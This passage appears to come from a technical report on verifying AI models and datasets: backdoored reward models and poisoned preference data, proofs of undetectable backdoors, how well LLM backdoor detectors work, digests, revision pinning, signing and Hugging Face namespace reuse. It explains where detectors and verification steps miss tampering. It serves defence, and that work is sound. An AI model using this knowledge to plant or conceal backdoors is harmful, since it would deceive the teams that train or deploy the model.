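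Teams also use reward models to choose training examples, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did when they kept the best of 32 answers to each prompt. If 1% of a model's answers are the kind the attacker wants and a corrupted reward model always ranks those first, they make up $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or 28%, of the chosen answers. Those examples may stay in a dataset long after the team stops using the reward model.

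There is little direct evidence about tampered downloads. The experiments in the previous section trained reward models on corrupted preference pairs, whereas a mirror operator would alter the finished model file. The operator could make the model's errors as large as they liked, so the published results may understate the danger for common kinds of answers.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

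Much of this matters more because the team cannot reliably tell whether a model is harmful by inspecting it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no general method of inspection can do this if certain cryptographic problems are hard.

Their theorems concern classifiers, which sort each input into one of two classes. A dishonest trainer delivers a classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every test $A$ that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time gives nearly the same results on $\tilde h$ as on an honestly trained classifier $h$:

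$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

The right-hand side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem size $n$ grows.

How widely this holds depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), as does nearly all of cryptography. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, so finding an input that activates it is as hard as forging a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help find such an input, but it may reveal an added mechanism in the network, which the construction doesn't try to hide.

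When the tester has all the weights and the training data, the proofs cover just two simple types of model. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights are chosen at random:

- For networks with cosine activations, trained by a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.
- For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard, a problem of finding a hidden direction in noisy data.

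In both cases the trainer can use the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

Neither of these proofs covers language models, which are deep transformers trained by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether similar backdoors could survive that kind of training. So a tester who has a language model's weights might still find every backdoor that people actually plant, but would need more than a careful search to conclude that a particular model has none.

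An attacker can do less with poisoned data than with direct access to the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors where the labels of poisoned examples are the model's only source of information about the activation rule. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be implanted this way.

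Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

The argument also covers poisoned preference pairs that act through a reward model. It applies only if the defender already has examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and a team that has just downloaded a file has none. It also doesn't cover weights that somebody has edited directly, which a mirror operator has the access to do. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so someone who has the weights may still be unable to recover the activating input efficiently.

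### What detectors find in language models

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded TrojAI, a program begun in 2020 to look for backdoors in finished models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that statistical analysis of weights is fast but loses much of its power on large models. Searching for the input that activates the backdoor worked better but took far more computing. They describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. They also found that models pick up accidental weaknesses that work like backdoors, so a detection doesn't prove that someone planted one.

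Several newer detectors target language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on backdoored models tending to memorize the data that created the backdoor. It gets the model to produce memorized text, picks out recurring fragments, and measures whether each one disturbs the model's internal activity as known triggers do. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original, summarized the difference on one page, and asked a language model to judge it.

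In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method tried thousands of short strings in prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behavior. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's outputs back to it and needs no access to the weights.

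| Detector | What it needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Bulut | The weights, the trusted original, clean fine-tuned versions of it, and a description of the intended change | 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the behavior to look for, and a list of strings that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Many strings on models that were easy to jailbreak |
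| *Output-to-Input Loops* | The ability to query the model | A trigger in 23 of 1,067 rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models |

The Microsoft scanner requires the least advance knowledge. The figures AI News reported for it look strong, but they come from backdoors that always produce the same output. When the backdoor instead made models write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner raised no false alarms on thirteen clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence level.

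Bulut's clean sample is much larger, but his detector has far more demanding requirements. The team must already trust the original model and be able to fine-tune clean versions for comparison. The main test used a model with 270 million parameters. Even there, the method missed all 48 backdoors in adapters (small add-on files that modify a model) and, in another test, all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a web address. A method that takes less compute, running both models on six example tasks and comparing their outputs, found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters, so reading the weights had no clear advantage. Bulut did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

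A false-alarm rate of 2.2% may be too high if backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, Bulut's rates would produce about 85 correct alarms and 2,185 false ones among 100,000 models, so fewer than 4% of the alarms would be correct.

The false-positive rate can also rise when honest publishers train in different ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that its detector flagged two clean models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After an adjustment for the size of the weight change, the detector cleared both models and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. A downloader could still get false positives from some other difference in training that nobody has adjusted for.

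Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender has neither a trusted original nor the training data, which is closer to the team's position if it distrusts the publisher. But they included the real trigger in their list of about 24,000 strings, which a team could do only by luck or by trying the whole vocabulary. No list covers every possible phrase, and some of their backdoors respond to a subject rather than a string. On one model, 97% of random strings already produced the harmful behavior, so a string's top rank did not show that it was the trigger. Also measuring how strongly each string suppresses the model's normal safety mechanism removed most of the misleading candidates. They still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

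The success rate in the output-to-input study is per round of probing. If rounds were independent, 100 of them would find a backdoor 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on 16% of clean models. But results varied by model. Triggers appeared in 7% of rounds on Qwen-3, and both false alarms came from Llama-3.2.

Detection gets much easier once the defender knows what to look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation of prompts with and without a trigger, but its researchers already knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the harmful behavior was known and tried to find what activates it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) separated all eight backdoored models from benign ones. Topics close to the real trigger also stood out,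 so a search might not need to hit the exact trigger.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

Comparing a file with the publisher's original avoids this uncertainty. Along with their attack, Fogel and colleagues published a verifier that relies on a manifest signed by the publisher. Before loading a model, it checks the signature, recomputes the digests, and rejects any file that is missing, added or changed. When they ran it on the full Qwen checkpoint, it accepted the original and rejected the altered version, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. The verifier needed no information about the trigger or the harmful behavior, and it worked despite the small size of the change.

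A check that covers only part of a model can miss an alteration. The altered model would have passed a check of the memory table alone, and also a check of everything except the memory component. For the same reason, a team should compare the tokenizer, template and configuration as well as the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem concerns a tester who must decide whether a model looks honestly trained, so it doesn't weaken digest comparison. If a mirror replaced a publisher's network with one that contains a provably undetectable backdoor, nobody could recognize the backdoor by studying the replacement, but the replacement's digest would still differ from the publisher's.

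Fogel and colleagues note that their verifier can't catch a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, a compromised signing system, or changes made after the check. A scan is worth running in those cases, but how much a clean result means depends on the attack. If the team starts with a 1% suspicion that a model has a fixed-output backdoor, a clean result from Microsoft's scanner, which missed 5 of 41, should lower it to about 0.12%. Bulut's detector missed the attacks on adapters every time, so a clean result from it should leave a 1% suspicion of a similar attack unchanged. A scan of full-precision weights can also miss a backdoor designed to appear only after quantization.

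The team in the running example has even fewer ways to detect tampering, because it downloaded a reward model. Microsoft's scanner starts by getting a model to write out what it has memorized, which a reward model can't do because it only outputs a score. The team could test the reward model on pairs with known answers, but Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned reward models showed normal accuracy on that kind of test. The team's best protection is a complete list of digests that came from the publisher by a route the mirror doesn't control.

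## Integrity: whether the bytes are the intended ones

An artifact has integrity if the bytes a team received are exactly the bytes it was meant to receive. Comparing digests checks only this. Authenticity concerns who chose those bytes, and safety concerns what they do to a model. A poisoned dataset still has integrity if it arrives exactly as its publisher released it.

The team has no trusted copy of the intended file $B$ to compare with the received file $R$, so it computes the digest $H(R)$ and compares that with a reference digest $d$. To conclude that $R = B$, the team has to assume that nobody can find a different file with the digest $d$, and that somebody computed $d$ from $B$. Cryptography makes the first assumption very safe, so most problems in practice come from the second.

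### One reversed label

Suppose the mirror's operator reverses one label among the 60,000 pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. The file keeps the same length and loads normally, but about half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 digest change. To hide the edit, the operator would need a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest as the original. No known method does much better than trying one file after another, which would take around $2^{256}$ attempts.

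The digest doesn't show how much changed. Reversing one label and reversing all 60,000 both give a value that looks unrelated to the original.

Finding any two files that share a digest is easier, because the attacker chooses both. For SHA-256 this would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is still infeasible. For SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit digests, researchers produced two such PDF files in 2017. Nobody has found a second preimage for SHA-1, so a mirror operator still can't forge a replacement for an honest publisher's file. But a dishonest contributor might prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, then swap them later. This is somewhat relevant to model hubs because Git, the version-control system underneath Hugging Face, normally identifies files by SHA-1. Recent versions of Git reject files made with the known technique.

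### Manifests and Merkle trees

A reward model is a folder of files, so the team needs a manifest that lists a digest for each file. Hashing the manifest gives a single value for the whole folder, which a publisher would usually sign. At 64 characters, this value is short enough to print in a paper or read over the phone. The team also has to reject any file the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise, someone could add a file, such as a chat template, and every listed digest would still match.

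A manifest is less useful when the team wants only part of a very large file. To check one slice of a 140 GB file against the file's digest, the team would have to download and hash all 140 GB. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. The publisher cuts the file into chunks, hashes each one, then hashes each pair of digests together, and repeats this until one digest, the root, is left.

With 1,048,576 chunks, which is $2^{20}$, each chunk is about 134 kB and the tree has 20 levels above the chunks. To prove that chunk $c$ belongs to the file, the mirror sends it along with the 20 neighboring digests $s_0, \dots, s_{19}$ on the way up. The team computes

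$$h_0 = H(c), \qquad h_{i+1} = H(h_i \,\|\, s_i) \ \text{ or } \ H(s_i \,\|\, h_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining two values end to end and the chunk's position determines the order. If $h_{20}$ equals the root, the chunk is genuine and in the right place. (Real designs also mark chunks and inner nodes differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.) The proof takes up 640 bytes, whereas a plain list of all the chunk digests would take up 34 MB. The root still has to reach the team by a route it trusts, just like any other reference digest.

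### What Hugging Face records and what its client checks

Most Hugging Face model and dataset repositories are Git repositories. Git identifies a small file, such as a configuration or a template, by the SHA-1 digest of its contents plus a short header, so running an ordinary SHA-1 tool on the file gives a different digest. Large files are stored separately. Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that the hub has moved this storage from Git LFS to a newer system, Xet, and that Git keeps only a small pointer file for each large file. The pointer contains the SHA-256 digest of the real file. For example, when a conversion bot added a weight file to EleutherAI's Pythia-2.8B repository, Git recorded three lines of text, one of which contained the digest.

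The client's local cache names files by the same identifiers. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, small files have 40-character hexadecimal names (SHA-1) and large files have 64-character ones (SHA-256).

The client takes a file's 64-character name from the ETag, a label that the server sends, so the name doesn't show that the client hashed the file. In an older release of the client, published as Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the plain download route does no hashing. It only compares the size of the received file with an expected size, which also comes from the server. Swapped answers in a preference pair and altered weights both pass this check because neither changes the file's length. Xet identifies pieces of a file by their hashes, but the client learns which hashes to request from the server's response.

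That source code is not the newest, as the library had reached version 1.25.1 by July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.25.1* (2026). The current documentation gives little reason to think the default has become stricter, at least for files already in the cache. Under the documented procedure, a program looking for a cached file should turn the requested version into a commit identifier, look for the file's path under that identifier, and use the file if it is there. The documented procedure includes no step that hashes the contents. On Windows machines that don't support symbolic links, the cache stores plain copies under their ordinary names, so the filename has no digest to compare with the contents.

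The contents get checked only if someone runs "hf cache verify". In the Hugging Face code that introduced this command, it fails if a file has changed, but only warns if a file is missing or extra, unless the user adds an option to treat that as an error. With the default settings, an added template file would not stop an automated pipeline.

HfHub, an independent client for the Elixir programming language, also leaves its SHA-256 check off by default. But it lets the caller supply the expected digest, so the team can use a value that never passed through the mirror.

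### What pinning a revision adds

A user can use the Hugging Face download tool to get a particular version by branch, tag or commit hash. Only the commit hash is fixed, because the repository's owner can later point a branch or tag at different files.

A commit hash works much like the root of a Merkle tree. Git computes it from a record that includes the digest of the folder listing. The listing contains the digest of every small file and every pointer, and each pointer contains the SHA-256 digest of a large file. The 40-character commit hash therefore determines the contents of the whole repository, including every label in the dataset.

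A team that pinned an earlier commit keeps getting the same files even if an attacker takes over the publisher's account and uploads new ones, as long as the hub serves the right files for that commit. A malicious mirror can still substitute other files, because the Python client sends it the commit hash and accepts what comes back without recomputing the chain of hashes from the files up to the commit. Git does recompute that chain when it fetches a repository, and Git LFS checks the digest of each large file it downloads. If the mirror supports these tools, using them to clone at a pinned commit is therefore a stronger check than passing the same hash to the Python client.

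Few public projects pin any of the artifacts they load. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel found 1,668 repositories that use Hugging Face libraries among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. They automatically scanned these for calls that load a model, tokenizer, dataset or file without giving a commit hash. They counted tags and branch names as unpinned, which is right for the reason above.

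The scan rated 1,618 repositories unsafe, 48 partly safe and 2 safe. Hinds and Kammel's summary figure of 99% includes the partly safe repositories. Counting only those rated unsafe gives 97%.

The scan examines code without running it, which limits what the percentage means. It counts a call in a tutorial or test the same as one in a production system, and it can't detect whether a team checks digests in another step or keeps its own vetted copy of the files. Popular GitHub projects may also differ from companies' private pipelines. Still, a high figure isn't surprising, because the unpinned call is the default and the shortest to type. Hinds and Kammel also wrote a rule for Bandit, a security scanner for Python code, so teams can find unpinned calls in their own code. They describe pinned revisions as immune to upstream manipulation, which is accurate for a stolen account but too strong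 when the upstream server is a mirror.

### Where the reference digest comes from

If a mirror supplies both a file and its digest, a match does not prove that the file is the intended one, because the mirror's operator can replace both. This applies to a checksum file in the download folder, the ETag, and the list that "hf cache verify" requests through the mirror. Fisa (2026) makes the general point in *Caleta* that a digest can show that a file matches an expected value, but not who supplied that value.

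These comparisons do catch accidents, such as a truncated download or a failing disk. They can't catch the person who controls the comparison.

The team's best option is often to get the digests directly from the hub and the files from the mirror. The team uses the mirror because its connection is slow, but a manifest of digests for a repository of 13 files is only a kilobyte or two, which even a very bad connection can carry. The request for the digests has to come from a program that isn't using the mirror's address, and the digests are only as trustworthy as the hub.

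If the network blocks the hub, the team needs another way to get the digest. The publisher may have printed it in a paper or on its own website, or a colleague at another institution may be able to supply it from a copy downloaded directly from the hub. The more independent sources the team checks, the more places an attacker would have to alter at once.

A team can also record the digests of its first downloads and compare later downloads against them. This takes little effort and exposes any later change, but if the first copy was already bad, the check will keep accepting it.

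Recorded digests can also help a team trace which models were trained on bad data. *AcroMELD* (2026), a paper on restoring fillable forms in PDF files, describes a training setup that records digests of each run's data, starting checkpoint, configuration and code. The paper includes the caveat that this doesn't make an experiment correct. But if the 60,000 pairs turned out to be bad six months later, a team with such records could find every model it had trained on them.

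### The Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

Even a digest obtained directly from the publisher identifies only what the publisher uploaded, which may not be what the publisher meant to upload. EleutherAI's Pythia models are a well-documented case. EleutherAI made them so that researchers could study how models change during training. According to the model card, EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b*, the group released 154 intermediate checkpoints for each model, each as a branch of the repository.

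Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used six Pythia models at eight points in training to study when information inside a model starts to affect its answers. Before taking any measurements, Xun hashed every weight file and required all the checkpoints of one model to have different digests, because a model's weights should differ between, for example, step 1,000 and step 64,000. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check because files with different step labels contained identical weights.

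Without this check, a researcher comparing early and late checkpoints could have concluded that nothing in the model changes during training. Xun notes that looking at file sizes or loading the files would not have revealed the problem. Comparing each file with the hub's digest wouldn't have either, because every file matched. Xun found the error only by comparing the digests with one another.

Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, had found the fault separately and traced it through five generations of uploads. Each generation has a standard model and one trained on text with the duplicates removed:

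| Upload | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No problem found | No problem found |
| 2 | Identical to upload 1 | Identical to upload 1 |
| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of an earlier upload's final checkpoint | Same fault |
| 4 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost matches the final deduplicated one | No problem found |
| 5 | Single-file weights have upload 4's fault, and split weights are copies of the deduplicated model at the same step | No problem found |

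The fifth upload has the plain name "pythia-2.8b". One of its branches could hold two different sets of weights, so the weights a researcher got presumably depended on which file format their software loaded by default.

A GitHub report in March 2026 described identical files from step 0 to step 6,300, but Li found that the duplication affected every checkpoint.

Xun's rule would have missed part of this. The split weights in the fifth upload change from step to step, so a search for duplicates within one model doesn't detect the problem. Somebody has to compare them with the deduplicated repository to see that they are the wrong model. Digests also can't reveal a near match. Li had to measure the similarity of the weight values to notice that the fourth upload was almost identical to another model's final checkpoint. The similarity was above 0.99, while two separately trained versions scored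 about 0.45.

Nothing in either account suggests an attack. The wrong files were copies of the project's own checkpoints, which looks much more like a mistake in an upload or conversion script. EleutherAI staff helped Li investigate, and the group was fixing the files when Li wrote about them.

Xun pinned the study to a revision known to be good. Pinning was also useful because the checkpoint labels are branch names, so the same label can return different weights after the repair. Two papers that both cite "step 1,000" may have studied different files.

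### Harmless changes that alter every digest

Two copies of a checkpoint can also have different digests even though their weights are identical. Besides the weights, a checkpoint saved during training usually contains the optimizer state, running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume. In an example from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a model with 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 GiB on disk, of which the weights account for 621 GiB. Deleting the rest before sharing the checkpoint reduces it to a third of its size and changes its digest, but doesn't change the model. In Olmo-core, changing how training is divided among processors also changes the digests, because it changes which pieces of the tensors go into which files, though not the tensors' values.

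A publisher who strips or re-saves a checkpoint can also publish a map from the old digests to the new ones, so that others can link the new file to the digest they recorded earlier. Like a digest, the map needs a trusted source, because a mirror could write one that links the genuine file's digest to that of its own file.

Hashing the tensors instead of the file avoids the need for a map. Gan and Ghodsi compute a digest for each layer's tensor and combine these into one for the model. If the tensors' names, order and values stay the same, so does the model's digest, however the file was written. The layer digests also show which layers changed. But tensor digests don't cover the tokenizer, template or configuration, which still need ordinary file digests. They also don't help with quantized copies, because quantization changes the values.

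The team could do the same with its dataset by agreeing with the publisher on a standard format for each pair and hashing the pairs in that format. Re-saving the 60,000 pairs with different compression would then leave the digest unchanged, but reversing one label would still change it.

### Between the check and the load

A correct digest describes the file as it was when it was hashed. Caleta, the program that Fisa describes, checks a model's size and SHA-256 digest and refuses to start if either is wrong. It then passes the file's location to separate software, which opens the file again. Anyone who can write to the disk could replace the file between the check and the second opening. Fisa lists this as an unsolved weakness and says that signed manifests and protected storage are separate requirements. A signature alone wouldn't prevent this, because the file could still be replaced after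 the signature was checked.

In a training pipeline, weeks can pass between checking data and using it. A team might check the preference pairs when they arrive, leave them on a shared disk, and read them again for every run.

Read-only storage helps prevent a file from changing after it is hashed, as long as the account running the training can't make the storage writable again. A program can also read the file into memory once, then hash and use that same copy.

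Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose checking the weights on the graphics processor that will run them, so that the bytes are verified where they are used. Their complete design depends on future hardware to protect the link between the processors. Their example PyTorch loader doesn't have this advantage yet. It has the same gap as Caleta, because it hashes the file and then opens it again to load the model.

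### What hashing costs

At 2 GB per second, hashing a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each (140 GB) takes 70 seconds. The Olmo training checkpoint, at about 2,000 GB, would take nearly 17 minutes, and the 60,000 preference pairs would take well under a second.

Actual speeds vary a lot. Spoczynski and Melara say 100 GB can take several minutes on an ordinary processor. But they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which implies 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or roughly a minute for 100 GB. These are rough figures, and a slow disk can limit speed more than the processor does.

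Graphics processors can hash much faster, but not by running ordinary SHA-256 on one long file. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so thousands of parallel processors would mostly sit idle. The usual solution is to split the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit the fine-tuning of private models, hashes fixed-size chunks in parallel and then hashes the list of results. Gan and Ghodsi use Merkle trees and also lattice hashing, in which the order of the blocks doesn't affect the result. To prevent someone from rearranging the blocks unnoticed, they attach each block's position to it before hashing.

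A digest made this way won't match the SHA-256 value on the hub, even for an identical file. The team can use it only with a reference digest made by the same method and with the same chunk size, which either the publisher or the team can compute, the team from a copy it has already verified.

Spoczynski and Melara report that their approach cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also report a time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can only apply to data already in GPU memory. By their own numbers, the connection from main memory carries 32 GB per second, so moving 140 GB takes over four seconds before any hashing starts.

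Hashing doesn't need to be this fast for a single download. A one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes to deliver 140 GB, and the team can hash the data as it arrives. Faster hashing helps when an organization loads the same weights onto hundreds of machines a day and wants to check them every time.

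## Authenticity: who published the bytes

To check a file against its digest, a team has to get the correct digest from a source the mirror doesn't control, and repeat this for every release. Signatures reduce that work because once the team knows the publisher's public key, or the login the publisher signs with, it can use the same information to check every later release.

An artifact is authentic if its bytes have a verified link to the publisher the team expected. If the mirror's operator reverses a label in the 60,000 pairs, that link breaks because the publisher's signature no longer matches the bytes. The operator can then sign the altered file with their own key, which produces a signature that matches the bytes but isn't the publisher's.

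In symbols, let the manifest $M$ list a digest $d_i$ for each file, and let $\sigma$ be the signature on $M$. A team that receives files $f_i$ should accept them only if

$$\text{Verify}(pk, M, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad H(f_i) = d_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $pk$ is a public key that the team has good reason to connect with the publisher. A computer can check both equations. Signing systems differ mainly in how the team makes the connection between $pk$ and the publisher, and most of the failures below happen there too.

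### From a folder of files to a signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains the model-signing library mentioned earlier. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025. Two months later, the file format became a separate specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the process:

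1. The publisher's tool hashes every file in the model's folder with SHA-256 or BLAKE2, another hash function.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in a standard format called in-toto, signs the statement, and wraps the two together.
4. It adds whatever a downloader needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one small file. The publisher uploads this file next to the model, whose own files don't change.
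5. The downloader's tool checks the signature, hashes the received files and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat tried this on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. Verification succeeded on the intact folder and failed after Red Hat deleted the configuration file, although the weights had not changed.

A publisher could sign each file separately instead, but a mirror could then combine files from different releases. This month's weights and last year's chat template would both have valid signatures, even though the publisher never released them together. A signature on the manifest also covers which files belong together.

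None of these steps requires the files to be weights. Signing datasets was still a future goal in April 2025, but *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) includes datasets among the files that one signature can cover. The publisher of the 60,000 pairs could presumably sign them today.

### Connecting a key to a publisher

The simplest option in OMS is a bare key. The publisher generates a key pair, keeps the private key and posts the public one. The team has to get the public key by a trusted route, and if someone steals the private key, the team has no standard way to find out.

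With a certificate, an authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular organization. The team can then use the authority's own certificate to check many publishers' keys. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, in which a publisher vouches for its own key, but these give a stranger no more assurance than a bare key.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets publishers sign without long-lived keys. The publisher's tool creates a new key pair for each signature, and the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, then issues a certificate that links the new public key to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The tool records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log, and nobody needs the private key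 again. An automated training job can follow the same process using its own identity.

The short-lived certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads the model, so the verifier relies on the log entry, whose timestamp shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The publisher can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't authorize, although this only works if someone audits the log.

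A shared secret offers much weaker protection than any of these. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, describes a Python library that can protect a saved model's manifest with an HMAC, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key $K$:

$$t = \text{HMAC}_K(M)$$

The verifier needs the same $K$ to recompute the tag, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Dhekne tested the library in eight situations. As she had predicted, it accepted both a forgery by another key holder and an old copy of a model with its old manifest.

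If the publisher of the preference pairs gave $K$ to every downloader, the mirror's operator could sign up as a downloader and get it too. A shared secret works better for the team's own storage. After checking the publisher's signature once, the team could tag the files with a secret that only its download and training machines hold, then check the tag before each run. Dhekne measured 3.3 seconds to verify 1 GiB, so a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes at that rate.

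| Method | What the team must know beforehand | Who could make a false signature or tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | Anyone who copies the private key |
| Certificate | The authority's certificate and the publisher's name | Anyone who copies the private key, or a dishonest authority |
| Sigstore | The publisher's login and its identity provider | Anyone who can log in as the publisher, a dishonest identity provider, or someone who controls Fulcio |
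| Shared secret | The secret | Everyone who holds the secret, including the team |

### Checking a signed model from IBM

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore and publishes instructions for checking the signatures. The user first checks that Git LFS has fetched the weight files, not just the pointer files, and that nobody has added, removed or changed anything in the folder. The user then installs the OpenSSF tool and runs one command. The command takes the model's folder, the signature file, the expected signer (an IBM email address for Granite previews) and the expected identity provider (IBM's login service). It excludes Git's internal folder and a Git settings file.

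Verifying a Sigstore signature requires checking both the signer's email address and the login provider that confirmed it. Sigstore accepts logins from several providers, and a careless one might let a stranger claim IBM's address.

Suppose the team gets a Granite model through the mirror, whose operator has altered the weights. If the operator leaves IBM's signature in place, the digests won't match. If the operator signs the altered model from a personal Google account, the new signature is mathematically valid and appears in the public log, but the command fails because the signer isn't IBM.

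A team can accidentally defeat this check by giving the command a signer's address taken from the signature file or from a model card that came through the mirror. If the mirror's operator signed the files, the command will then only confirm that the operator's signature came from the operator. IBM publishes the expected address on its own website, which the mirror doesn't control.

The operator could also delete the signature file. A pipeline that checks signatures only when it finds them would then load the altered model. To prevent this, the team needs a list of publishers who sign their releases and must reject any unsigned release from them. IBM still calls its signing experimental and warns that later changes may break it, so a check could also fail without any tampering.

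NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalog, using OMS with a certificate. Users download the model, signature and certificate from NGC, so they can detect whether a third-party mirror altered the model. However, an intruder in NGC could replace all three undetected, unless the team had saved the certificate earlier. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification tool before installing it, because a tampered tool could approve any file.

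NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature establishes that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to rely on NVIDIA having checked carefully that it matches Meta's release.

Signatures have no effect unless someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, notes that NVIDIA does provide signatures but that checking them during the download is still a manual step.

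### Signing datasets as they load

Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for checking artifacts on a graphics processor, signs datasets as well as models. Datasets are awkward to check during training because examples are shuffled and often drawn from several sources. A single batch might contain 20 pairs from one publisher and 12 from another, in random order, so a digest of either publisher's file can't verify it.

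Sentry stores a digest and a source label with each example. As batches arrive, it adds up the digests for each source with a lattice hash, which gives the same total regardless of their order. After one full pass through the data, each source's total should equal the value its publisher signed.

Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 images and about 40,000 short texts. With 32 examples per batch, the check took 13% of the loading and preparation time for the images and 5% for the texts. On an ordinary processor, it took 41% for the images and 76% for the texts. The stored digests and source labels made the text dataset 5% larger. Checking the signatures of 128 publishers took 128 milliseconds in total.

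Sentry's fastest method usually hashed models 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU did. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, so the overhead for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is unknown.

The total is complete only after the last batch, so Sentry would detect altered pairs only after the model had trained on them once. The team would have to discard that run or check the data in a separate pass before training.

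Gan and Ghodsi compute each digest from an example's raw data and describe the label as a separate field. If a publisher handled preference pairs that way, someone could reverse all 60,000 labels without changing the total. Hashing the prompt, both answers and the label together would prevent this.

### When an account name changes hands

Most downloaders identify a model by its hub name, which combines the owner's account name and the model's own name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an owner deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can re-register the account name. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old name, and every program that requests the model by name will get the replacement. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

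If the original owner deletes the account, requests for the model fail until someone registers the name again, which gives users some warning. Users get no warning if the owner first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If someone then registers the old name, the new account takes priority over the redirect, and users receive the replacement model without any requests having failed.

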